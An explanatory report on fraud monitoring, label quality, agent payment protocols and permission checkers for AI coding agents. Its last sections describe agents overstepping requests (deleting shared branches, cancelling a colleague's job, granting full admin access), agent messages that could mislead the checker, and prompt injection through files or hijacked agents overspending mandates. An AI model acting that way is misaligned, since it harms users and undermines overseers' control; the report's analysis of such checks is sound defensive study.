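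UK Finance and Frontier date scams differently, so the 19% rise in scam losses that UK Finance reports for 2025 does not necessarily contradict Frontier's evaluation. UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the case, while Frontier counts it when the customer pays. A 2023 investment scam that the victim discovered in 2025 therefore adds to UK Finance's 2025 total but not to Frontier's figure for the period after the rule.

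To compare periods fairly, Frontier counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which made up 80% of the known value in 2023. UK Finance objects that this undercounts romance and investment scams, which can take months or years to surface. The objection is serious because investment scams alone accounted for 38% of losses in UK Finance's 2025 data. The evaluation gives good reason to think that scams that victims notice quickly have declined. Frontier draws no conclusion about scams that take longer to notice, because many victims who paid after October 2024 had not yet reported a fraud when it collected its data.

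## How anyone learns whether the monitor was right

Calculating a monitor's recall or precision requires knowing which payments were really fraudulent. A label is a record of whether a payment was fraudulent. Banks use labels to measure a monitor and to train its successor, so wrong or missing labels can distort both the measurement and the training.

### From payment to label

Suppose a thief uses a customer's card details to buy a £500 television. If the monitor flags the payment, an investigator may phone the customer, and the bank labels the payment fraudulent or genuine based on her answer. Otherwise the bank learns nothing until she notices the purchase and disputes it, and the dispute takes time to process. If she never notices, the bank eventually labels the payment genuine because she didn't dispute it.

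*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that on one real system, only 1% of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Disputes can take longer. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud monitor, Manapat recommends leaving out the latest 60 days of payments when training a model, because a cardholder may take two months to dispute one.

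Most earlier research assumed that all labels arrive almost immediately. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, built a more realistic simulation. Each day, investigators check the 100 cards that the model ranks as riskiest and label all recent payments on them. The labels for all other payments arrive seven days later.

The investigators' labels are up to date, but they are few and mostly concern suspicious cards. The delayed labels cover everything but may be out of date. The researchers therefore trained one model on each set of labels and averaged the two fraud probabilities. The table compares this method with others on 54.8 million online card payments from 2014 and 2015, of which 0.24% were fraudulent.

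| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, in separate models | 37 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| All labels from the past week, with no delay | 30 | 0.96 |
| Both groups, in one model | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |

The setup in the third row is impossible in practice, but it shows the effect of delay. A model trained on a week of current labels found 30 fraudulent cards per 100 checks, while one trained on a similar amount of older data found 25. Training separate models on the delayed labels and the investigators' labels worked better than training one model on both, because it kept the delayed labels from outweighing the investigators' labels.

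The delay in labels also limits what a bank can know about how well its monitor is working today. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels cannot guarantee anything about current payments without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. Until the labels arrive, the bank's records would look the same whether the payments approved this morning were all legitimate or all fraudulent.

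### Payments that never get a label

When a monitor blocks a payment, no money moves, so the customer has nothing to dispute and the payment may never be labeled fraudulent or legitimate. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains that people eventually find out whether a payment was fraudulent only if the monitor let it through.

Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) links the term to a 2017 study of bail, in which nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Lenders have the same problem because they never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

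An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Of 1,000 payments from unfamiliar countries, 284 are fraudulent, or about 28%. The monitor blocks 800 payments, 280 of them fraudulent, and lets the other 200 through, 4 of them fraudulent. The bank's estimate of the fraud rate depends on how it treats the blocked payments.

| Treatment of the 800 blocked payments | Calculation | Estimated fraud rate |
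|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 / 200 | 2% |
| Count them all as fraud | 804 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Let a random 5% through and count each of those 20 times | (14 × 20 + 4) / 1,000 | 28% |

A new monitor trained without the blocked payments would learn to treat unfamiliar countries as fairly safe, and might start letting the fraud through. If the bank counted every blocked payment as fraud, the new monitor would learn to repeat the old one's false alarms.

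Manapat gives an example in which a fraud model retrained after a year performs much worse than the original. Fraudsters adapt, but he attributes the drop mainly to the original model, which had blocked so much fraud that the new model's training data was distorted.

The random sample in the table corrects the bias but costs the bank money. The bank lets 40 payments through, and on average 14 of them are fraudulent, which costs £7,000 at £500 each. The other 26 customers avoid a false alarm, which saves £520 at the £20 per false alarm assumed earlier. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) reports that online businesses commonly use such control groups despite the high cost.

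A service can reduce the cost by sampling unevenly. Manapat suggests letting through more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores. The service then weights each payment by one divided by its chance of getting through. These weights make the estimates less stable, because a single payment can count as 10,000. Stripe's early estimates of precision and recall jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period they covered.

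This weighting works because the service chose the probabilities itself. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a similar correction on investigators' labels, and the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 checks fell from 32 to 26. The correction gave the least weight to the riskiest payments because they were the most likely to be checked, but those payments were the most useful for finding fraud.

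Some losses are too serious for this kind of experiment. A bank could hardly let through a random 5% of suspected investment scams to find out which are real, because customers could lose their savings. It can instead have analysts investigate a random sample, though this takes time. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends adding some randomness to insurers' investigations, because checking only the most suspicious claims can give a false picture of fraud.

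Deng simulated random audits of online payments that software would otherwise have approved or blocked alone. The software could make these decisions only where past audits supported them, and analysts reviewed everything else. With 5% audited, analysts reviewed 27% of all payments, including the audits. At 10% this fell to 23%, because the extra evidence let the software decide more cases. At 30% it rose to 38%, because the audits added more reviews than they saved.

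### Labels that are wrong

When a customer overlooks a fraud, the bank labels the transaction legitimate. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 frauds, and victims never report 5 of the 20 it missed. Its recall will appear to be 80 out of 95, or 84%. The next model will also learn from five frauds labeled legitimate.

Unreported fraud is hard to estimate because there are no complaints to count. Fraud that is reported late is also missed at first. In Britain, 15% of authorised payment scams take more than six months to report, so a bank that waited only 60 days for reports would initially label at least that share of them genuine.

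Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. In first-party fraud, often called friendly fraud, a customer makes a genuine purchase, then denies making it to get a refund while keeping the goods. Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) gives the highest figure in the table. Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number* (2026) collects the estimates from Juniper Research and Visa. The last estimate comes from PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026).

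| Producer of the estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chargebacks911 | Friendly fraud as a share of chargebacks | 43.8% |
| Juniper Research | Friendly fraud as a share of chargebacks | 22% |
| Visa | Friendly fraud as a share of fraudulent disputes | About 20%, up to 30% for high-volume merchants |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | False claims as a share of money lost to fraud | 4.5% |

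The estimates measure different things, but even the two that measure a share of chargebacks differ by a factor of two. Chargebacks911 sells chargeback management services, and its figure comes from the responses of more than 250 merchants, who may not know why a customer disputed a payment. The problem seems to be growing. The PYMNTS figure is roughly double the previous year's, and Visa (2026) reports that 64% of the more than 1,200 merchants surveyed had seen an increase.

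Visa's definition of the term also includes customers who deny a purchase by mistake. Toohey (2026), in *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud" — but it's often the only option*, objects that some of these customers have a real complaint and no other way to pursue it.

False denials can make a monitor's recall look lower than it is. Suppose customers dispute 1,000 payments, and the monitor flagged 500 of them. Its recall appears to be 50%. If 22% of the disputes are false, and the monitor flagged none of those payments because they looked normal, its real recall is 500 out of 780, or 64%. If 43.8% are false, its real recall is 500 out of 562, or 89%.

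Denials are even harder to interpret when an agent made the payment. A customer who disputes the cottage deposit may never have allowed it, have forgotten what she asked for, or simply regret the booking.

### Can anyone confirm intent afterwards?

With a stolen card, there is at least a fact for the bank to discover, namely who made the payment. Bhatia and Neuman argue that no later discovery can settle whether an agent's action matched what the user wanted. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

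1. Later evidence can show whether an action followed the rules. If the limit was £900, anyone can check what the agent spent.
2. Later evidence cannot show whether the action matched the user's intent, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe it.
3. Complaints, corrections and approval rates are poor substitutes. They measure what users tolerate, and the outcome influences them.
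4. Calibrating a threshold means comparing scores with the truth.
5. Therefore, nobody can objectively calibrate a threshold for intent.

The cottage deposit illustrates the third premise. If the weather is lovely, the customer may say that the agent did just what she wanted, but if it rains all week, she may say that she only asked for a search. The agent took the same action on the same information in both cases.

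Users can record their wishes beforehand, which works for anything they think to mention. If the customer writes "don't pay anything without asking me", a monitor can check the deposit against that rule, and the weather does not affect what she wrote. But she may not have considered deposits, or she may have written the rule without expecting the last good cottage to be booked within the hour. Bhatia and Neuman make a similar distinction about Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google. It ties purchases cryptographically to limits on the amount, merchant and time, but it only passes along the user's open-ended instructions, without claiming to enforce them.

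Another reply is that many cases are clear. Nobody who asks for a tidy folder wants to lose the only copy of a live system's passwords. It would be unreasonable to doubt that label, even though we can't observe the user's mind. Fraud labels also often depend on what a customer says, and banks find them useful even though some customers falsely deny transactions they made. So the second premise seems too strong if it means we can never know what someone wanted.

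But clear cases help less in setting a threshold. A monitor will probably give deleting the passwords a very high risk score and a web search a very low one. The threshold has to separate the doubtful cases in between, such as the deposit. If the customer had no view about deposits when she made the request, there may be no fact about what she intended. Asking how she would judge the deposit if fully informed avoids part of that problem, but someone still has to estimate her answer.

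The most useful reply is that a noisy label can still calibrate a score. Take all the actions that received a similar score. Let $p$ be the share that users did not want, $a$ the chance that a user objects to an unwanted action, and $b$ the chance that a user objects to a wanted one. The share of actions that draw an objection is

$$o=ap+b(1-p),\quad\text{so}\quad p=\frac{o-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose users object to 60% of unwanted actions and 2% of wanted ones. If they object to 13.6% of the actions in this group, then 20% of the actions were unwanted. This estimate is right even though labels based on users' objections are often wrong.

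This calculation requires knowing $a$ and $b$. If users objected to only 30% of unwanted actions, the same 13.6% would mean that 41% were unwanted. To find out which figure is correct, we need some actions with reliable labels, and getting such labels is the problem Bhatia and Neuman started with. If users approve everything without looking, $a$ and $b$ are almost equal, so objections provide almost no information about how many actions were unwanted.

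Even without these figures, developers can use feedback from users to check whether a score ranks actions sensibly, as long as $a$ is larger than $b$ and both stay the same across scores. Under those conditions, a group with more objections contains more unwanted actions. The feedback can't show that a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance. Bhatia and Neuman are right that nobody should call intent "verified", but their argument doesn't rule out rough calibration, especially if developers check some of the labels more carefully.

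### Labelling an agent's actions

There are four main ways to get labels for what agents do.

| Source of the label | Whose judgement it records | Can it cover blocked actions? | Can the outcome influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User denials | The user's | Rarely | Yes |
| Later review | A reviewer's reading of the request | Yes | Only if the reviewer knows it |
| Written reference answers | The test designer's | Yes | No |
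| Model judges | A language model's reading of the request | Yes | Only if the model has access to it |

User denials come from the person whose wishes matter, but she can object only to what she notices. If an agent deletes a file she needs once a year, she may not complain until eleven months later, or she may assume she lost the file herself.

A reviewer can compare the user's request with the record of the agent's tool calls. Even if a call was blocked, the record shows what the agent was about to do, so the reviewer can judge the call without letting it run. This is an advantage over card payments, and it avoids much of the selective-labels problem. But the reviewer is judging whether the user allowed the action more than whether the user wanted it, and reviewers may disagree when the request is vague. A later section illustrates this with annotators' agreement on a test called AuthorizationPairs.

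With written reference answers, a test designer invents a task and decides in advance which actions are acceptable. For the folder of five files, the answer might allow the agent to delete the two rubbish files and nothing else. These labels are available immediately, and developers can reuse them for every new monitor. However, the user is imaginary, so the designer decides what she meant. The mix of actions is also artificial, so the test can't supply a real base rate.

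Model judges are language models that label actions by following written instructions. They can label far more actions than people can, but the base-rate problem applies to them too. Suppose that 0.1% of a million actions are unauthorised, and that a judge recognises 90% of those but also wrongly marks 1% of the legitimate ones. It will mark 900 unauthorised actions and 9,990 legitimate ones, so unauthorised actions will look about eleven times as common as they are. A judge may also miss the same unauthorised actions as the monitor, particularly if both use the same model, and their agreement would then make the monitor look better than it is.

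A developer could have people check the judge on a random sample that includes actions it did not mark. For a few of these, the developer could also ask the users, explaining exactly what the agent did but not how it turned out. That would give estimates of $a$ and $b$ for the cheaper labels. Finding many rare failures would take a large sample, and even Anthropic's test of its permission checker, covered in the section after next, had only 52 labelled overeager actions.

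## What banks and merchants can see when an agent pays

When a customer buys running shoes online herself, the shop can record how she types and scrolls, which laptop she uses and where she connects from. If an AI agent buys them for her, much of this evidence describes the agent instead, and some of it looks the same for everyone who uses that agent.

How much an agent changes what banks and merchants can see depends on where it runs. A local agent, such as Claude for Chrome, works in a browser on the customer's computer, while a cloud agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, works in one on a company's servers.

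| Signal | Local agent | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, mouse and scrolling | The agent's | The agent's |
| Device and browser | Hers | Similar for many of the agent's users |
| Network address | Hers | A data centre's, or a stranger's home connection |
| Cookies from earlier visits | Often hers | The agent's own, or none |
| Time of purchase | Partly the agent's choice | Partly the agent's choice |
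| Account history, delivery address and payee | Still available | Still available |

The shared signals are much less useful for identifying her. Suppose that one login in a million comes from her laptop, and that half of her own logins do. In the LinkedIn formula, the ratio for that device is 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, which is very strong evidence that she is the one logging in. If instead 5% of all logins come from a cloud agent's standard browser, and half of hers do, the ratio is 0.1. The familiar browser then cuts the odds of an attack only tenfold, and it does so even when a thief who has her password is using the same agent.

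The signals in the last row are still available, but they may mean something different. An agent that compares fifty shops will often choose one she has never used, so a new payee becomes weaker evidence of fraud. If she tells it to wait for a price drop, a purchase at four in the morning is no longer odd. The delivery address probably remains more reliable, because a thief still has to send the shoes somewhere, although the shop may know the address when the bank does not.

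### Telling agents from people

Typing and mouse movements can show that an agent is present, though they no longer identify the customer. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The students moved the mouse in continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked.

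The agents' typing differed from the students' just as clearly. ChatGPT Agent and two others pasted text, and Claude normally filled in fields without pressing any keys. Three agents did press keys, but the gaps between their keystrokes averaged 1 to 10 milliseconds and were far shorter and more regular than the students'.

The researchers trained a model to tell the seven agents and the students apart. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect result. Using behaviour alone, the model scored 0.999, but only 0.63 to 0.80 on a task it had not seen in training. Adding device and browser details raised the score on unseen tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97.

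The combined model made no errors on familiar tasks, but only about 109 of its test sessions came from people. Even if those sessions were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2.7%. If 1% of a shop's visitors were agents, a model with that rate would flag about 268 people for every 100 agents, and only 27% of its alerts would be right. The study is good evidence that these agents behave differently from these students, but it doesn't show that a shop could act on every alert.

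*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) examines only technical traces, not behaviour. Six agents and several older kinds of bot visited test websites, which recorded each visitor's network address, how its browser set up the encrypted connection, and what the browser reported about itself. The address alone identified the visitor 60% of the time, and all three together did so 99% of the time.

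Cloud agents were generally the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent always connected through Cloudflare's European network and reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria found the same screen size and number of cores. Local agents were harder to recognise because they used the researchers' own addresses and had similar connections. The human visits all came from two of the researchers' laptops, so the 99% result is better evidence that agents can be distinguished from each other than that they can be distinguished from the public.

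Recognising an agent also does little to help banks and merchants tell whether a payment is fraudulent. If thieves and genuine customers are equally likely to use an agent, its presence doesn't change the odds of fraud.

### Purchases that fail because an agent made them

A monitor built for human customers may still treat a cloud agent as suspicious. When a customer first buys something through one, the bank or shop may see a new device, an unfamiliar IP address and a foreign country. All three have the same cause, which is that the agent runs on a remote computer, as in the earlier example of the hotel computer.

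In Ali and colleagues' experiment, changing a single factor often made a card payment fail, and a cloud agent could change several. This suggests a risk that agents' payments will be wrongly declined, but people made the payments in that experiment, and neither of the 2026 studies of agents tested card payments. Measuring the risk properly would require comparing the same customers' purchases with and without an agent, and checking whether the declined ones were legitimate.

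Some sales would fail before the bank saw them. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Cloudflare's bot check, Turnstile, left ChatGPT Agent stuck on a verification page. Such a block would be a false alarm if a customer had sent the agent to buy shoes.

An agent may even be blocked because it identifies itself. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Only Manus was fully blocked, probably because it identifies itself to Cloudflare. A merchant that wants to sell to agents therefore needs a way to let in those that identify themselves.

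### How an agent identifies itself

An agent can identify itself with a digital signature. Its provider creates the signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If someone alters the signed text, the check fails.

Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, applies this to web traffic. The agent signs part of each request it sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against the provider's public key. ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests this way.

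Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping. The signature covers the page's address and includes an expiry time and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. A shop that checks it learns that a recognised agent recently sent this request to this page. Visa has a commercial interest in agents' purchases going through, but a shop can interpret the signature without trusting Visa's claims about fraud.

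Identification is voluntary, and Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria list four of their seven agents as not using Web Bot Auth. A valid signature also doesn't show who is using the agent. A thief who opens an account with a reputable provider may get the same signature as an honest customer.

### How a signed mandate works

A signed mandate deals with permission. It is a cryptographically signed record of the limits a customer set for an agent's purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to standardise such records. If the customer wants the agent to buy the shoes while she is away, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would have the purchase run roughly as follows:

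1. The agent turns her request into limits, such as one pair from a list of acceptable products, at most £100, from certain shops.
2. A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows her the limits. She approves them, for instance with her fingerprint.
3. That program creates two signed "open" mandates, one limiting what the agent may buy and one limiting what it may pay. Both name the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them.
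4. The agent finds a pair for £82, and the shop signs a checkout listing the shoes and the price.
5. The agent signs two "closed" mandates accepting that checkout. They contain a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the checkout.
6. The company that supplies her card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against her payment limits. The shop checks the shoes against her purchase limits.
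7. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

If she is present at the end, she can approve the final checkout herself, and the open mandates are unnecessary.

The signature in the third step can come from the customer's own credential or from a key held by a trusted agent provider, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an academic security analysis of AP2. If it comes from her credential, it is evidence that someone able to unlock her key approved the limits. A signature made with the provider's key is evidence only that the provider says she approved them. That may be enough for a shop, but it is much weaker evidence in a dispute between the customer and the provider.

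Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft standard developed with Google, adds a link to the user's card. The provider of the card details signs a credential, valid for about a year, that ties the key on the user's device to her identity and the last four digits of the card. Her device then signs the limits on the agent's purchases, which last from 24 hours to 30 days if the agent will act alone. When the agent buys something, it signs the purchase in two parts, one for the shop and one for the payment network. Both parts last about five minutes, and a matching code shows that they belong together.

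| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's signature on a web request | This agent sent the request | Who is using it, and for what |
| Card provider's, in Verifiable Intent | This device key belongs with this card | Who is holding the device |
| Customer's, on the open mandates | Someone with access to her key approved the limits | Whether she read them |
| Shop's, on the checkout | The shop offered these goods at this price | Whether the shop is honest |
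| Agent's, on the closed mandates | The agent with permission accepted this checkout | Whether someone had tricked it |

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which agents and shops can use alongside AP2, requires the checkout mandate to include the shop's signature. The signature accepting the purchase also covers the shop's signature, so the shop can't later claim it offered different terms.

Mandates can also restore a little of the lost evidence. AP2 has an optional field for risk signals collected when the mandate was created. If the user approves the mandate's limits on her own phone, a bank could learn that the permission came from a familiar device, even though the purchase came from an unfamiliar cloud browser. But she may have approved the limits days earlier, so this is weak evidence of who controls the agent when it pays.

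Mastercard, which is promoting its own standard, describes Verifiable Intent as a "shared source of truth" for customers, shops and card issuers. That description is fair only for the facts the signatures cover. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of an earlier version of AP2, points out that correct signatures do not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, both AP2 and Verifiable Intent are now with the Alliance for standardisation, so the details may change.

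### Running shoes under £100, delivered by Friday

"Running shoes" is too vague to check against a mandate. AP2 limits items by product identifier, so the agent has to turn the phrase into a list of particular shoes. The price is easy to check, but the delivery date is not, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a limit on the payment date but not on the delivery date. An agent could pay on Thursday for shoes that arrive the following Tuesday and not break any limit.

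| What goes wrong | Would the mandate stop it? |
|---|---|
| The shoes cost £120 | Yes |
| The agent orders two pairs | Yes, if the limit is one |
| The shop is not on her list | Yes |
| The shoes arrive on Tuesday | No |
| The shoes are the wrong size | Sometimes |
| The shop does not accept returns | No |
| The shop is fake, and the agent put it on the list | No |

Whether a mandate can exclude the wrong shoe size depends on the product identifier. AP2's example of a product code includes the size, a women's 9, so a mandate listing only that code would exclude a size 8. But if the agent had listed size 8 by mistake and the user approved the list without noticing, the wrong shoes would pass every check. Verifiable Intent treats size, colour and brand as descriptive information and does not enforce them.

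Some of these gaps look fixable. AP2 lets developers define new limits, and its sample checkout already has lines about shipping and returns. A shop could sign a promised delivery date and a program could compare that date with Friday, although this would check only the promise, not the actual delivery. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet her request can also bring her back to confirm the purchase.

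The fake shop is a harder problem. It can sign a checkout for shoes that do not exist as easily as an honest shop can for real ones. The shop also has to check the goods against her purchase limits, and a criminal has no reason to do so. The wallet and the payment network check the amount and the payee, but a fake shop on the approved list passes both checks. Stopping this payment requires evidence from outside the mandate, such as complaints about the account that receives the money.

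AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. It argues that limits still keep the worst loss within known bounds. This is a strong reason to use mandates, because a hijacked agent with a £100 limit is much less dangerous than one with unrestricted use of the user's card.

This limit holds only if someone tracks the total spent under the mandate. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to approve a second checkout under the same open mandate unless the first has been rejected, but this relies on the agent to comply, even though AP2 treats it as a possible attacker. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. If none did, a hijacked agent could use one £100 mandate at three shops and spend up to £300.

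### Who holds the evidence

The agent's provider has the user's conversation with the agent, so it can tell whether she asked for a size 6. It may also have a record of the pages the agent read and the shops it rejected. The shop has the order and the delivery address. The user's bank has her account history and past disputes, and may learn from other banks whether people have complained about the payee.

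AP2 keeps much of this separate on purpose. The shop receives the checkout mandate, which identifies the goods. The wallet, the payment network and the shop's payment processor receive the payment mandate, which gives the amount and payee but only a hash of the order. A technique called selective disclosure lets the agent reveal only the limits each recipient needs to check. If she had approved five shops, for example, the one that made the sale wouldn't need to see the other four.

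This protects her privacy, but it also prevents anyone from seeing the whole purchase. If the shoes are the wrong size, the conversation may reveal the mistake, but the bank's records will not. If the shop is fake, the bank may have a warning that the provider lacks. During a dispute, the hash can link the two mandates, but AP2 does not yet define a way to retrieve the checkout mandate automatically.

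Combining the records would help with both problems, but it would expose a lot of private information. The user may have told the agent that she needs cushioned shoes because of a medical condition, or that £100 is her limit because she has lost her job. Her bank does not need to know either to process an £82 payment. If the bank shared its records with the agent's provider, the provider would see her salary, rent and medical bills.

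As a compromise, the provider could send the bank a score for how well the purchase matches her request, without the conversation. Bhatia and Neuman object that the bank would have to trust a number it can't check or reconstruct. They argue that a bare score is worse than none if the recipient takes it at face value, because it looks like verified data. They also conjecture that companies can't pass on this kind of trust without passing on the evidence.

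That seems too pessimistic for a bank that handles many purchases from the same provider, because the bank could check the scores against later disputes. If customers dispute 4% of low-scoring purchases and 0.1% of high-scoring ones, the score is useful even though the bank never reads a conversation. But disputes are imperfect labels, a new version of the agent could change what the scores mean, and a provider that earns money from completed sales has a reason to score them generously. The objection is much stronger for a small shop that sees an agent once and has no history to test the score against.

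### Who pays when she disputes the purchase

Mandates provide evidence for a dispute, but they do not determine who bears the loss. AP2 and Verifiable Intent both leave dispute procedures to others. Liability therefore depends on payment law, which mostly predates shopping agents.

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer should therefore get her money back if a thief used an agent to spend it. If her own agent paid £82 for shoes in the wrong size, within limits she had approved, she probably authorised the payment, and her complaint is about the purchase, not the payment. British shoppers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery, but this is unlikely to help if the shop is fake.

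A purchase that exceeds her limits is harder to classify. If she signed a mandate with a £100 limit and the agent paid £150, the mandate is good evidence that she never consented. Without a mandate, the agent may have used her login, and the bank could argue that the correct login was enough because consent has to take the form that she and the bank agreed. She could reply that a recorded login doesn't necessarily prove authorisation. But customers must take reasonable steps to keep their login details safe, and she could lose the refund if giving those details to an agent counted as gross negligence.

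If the shop is fake, the compulsory refunds for authorised payment scams won't help her, because they cover bank transfers and she paid by card. Her bank may be able to recover the money through the card network's chargeback process. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes credit card companies share responsibility for some purchases that go wrong, but only for items costing more than £100, so it doesn't cover her £82 shoes.

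American law may be less favourable to her. Under Regulation E, a debit card payment generally isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the card or access code to the person who made it, unless she had told the bank that person no longer had permission. For credit cards, a use is unauthorised only if the person making it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Both rules refer to a person, so it is unclear how they apply to software. If the agent or its provider counts as a person, a customer who handed over her card details could be liable for a purchase she had told the agent not to make.

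She might then bring a claim against the provider for ignoring her instructions. The best evidence would be the conversation and the record of what the agent did, and the provider holds both.

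## How permission checkers compare an agent's action with the request

The software that runs an agent can compare an action with the request behind it because it has the user's own words, the exact command the agent is about to run and the record of every earlier step. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security staff use this information when they get an alert about a coding agent. Ordinary logs show that a file changed or a program started. The agent's logs also contain the request, which helps staff tell expected behaviour from a mistake.

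A permission checker is a model that uses this evidence to decide, in place of the user, whether to approve or block an agent's proposed action. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built one into their coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer.

### Which actions reach the checker

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally showed the user a permission prompt (a request to approve one action) before most commands and file changes. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews those actions instead. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August.

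Most actions never reach the checker, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent can read and search files without review because this changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. The checker reviews nearly everything else, including web requests, changes to files outside the project, and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

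Users can write rules that approve certain commands in advance, but auto mode suspends the broadest rules. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule approving some shell commands, and that these rules were often this broad.

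Two cases adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log show what the checker should block. In the first, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and it can exist on the programmer's computer, a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some, and issued a command to delete those. The checker should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

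In the second case, a user wrote "cancel my job", where the job was a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to a colleague.

Each action was related to the user's request, but the checker's instructions require more than that. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and these users hadn't named the branches or the job. This rule will sometimes block what the user wanted. For example, if the user in the job case had only one job running, deleting it was exactly what she asked for.

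The comparison is easier when the request states a limit. In an incident Anthropic describes, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the checker blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

### Two stages of checking

The checker first reads the material and answers yes or no without reasoning first. Its instructions for this stage are to "err on the side of blocking". If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the same model rereads the material, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. Since most actions pass the first stage, Anthropic uses the slower reasoning only on the few that don't.

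Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 legitimate calls, the first stage would flag 850, and the second would clear 810 of those and block the other 40. The second stage cannot block anything the first stage allowed, and it also clears some bad actions that the first stage had caught.

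Adding the second stage is still worthwhile if false blocks are a nuisance. An alert from the first stage alone multiplies the odds that an action is unauthorised by about 11 (it flags 93.4% of unauthorised actions, divided by 8.5% of authorised ones). A block by both stages multiplies the odds by about 208 (83% divided by 0.4%).

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and compare designs, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases.

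### Why the checker doesn't read the agent's explanation

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they could lead the checker to make a bad decision. For example, an agent that has picked the wrong job might write that the job "is definitely agent-owned", and the checker might treat that as true.

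Planted text would usually enter through tool results, so hiding them from the checker protects it from prompt injection. The checker often doesn't need them. If a file contains instructions to post the user's passwords to a website, the checker can block the post without reading the file, because the user never asked for the post.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the checker worse at recognising overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. The checker missed the fewest overeager actions without the user's messages, the agent's messages or tool results, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. The user's messages therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms, because they can show that the user allowed a command that looks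 dangerous on its own.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete job abc123, this design keeps the checker from seeing the list of jobs the agent found. The checker therefore can't tell whether abc123 was the user's only job, one of several, or a name the agent made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design protects against planted text.

Anthropic has since restored some evidence from sources that are harder to manipulate. Its current documentation says the checker also reads the project's standing instructions. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself looks for any and reports the result to the checker.

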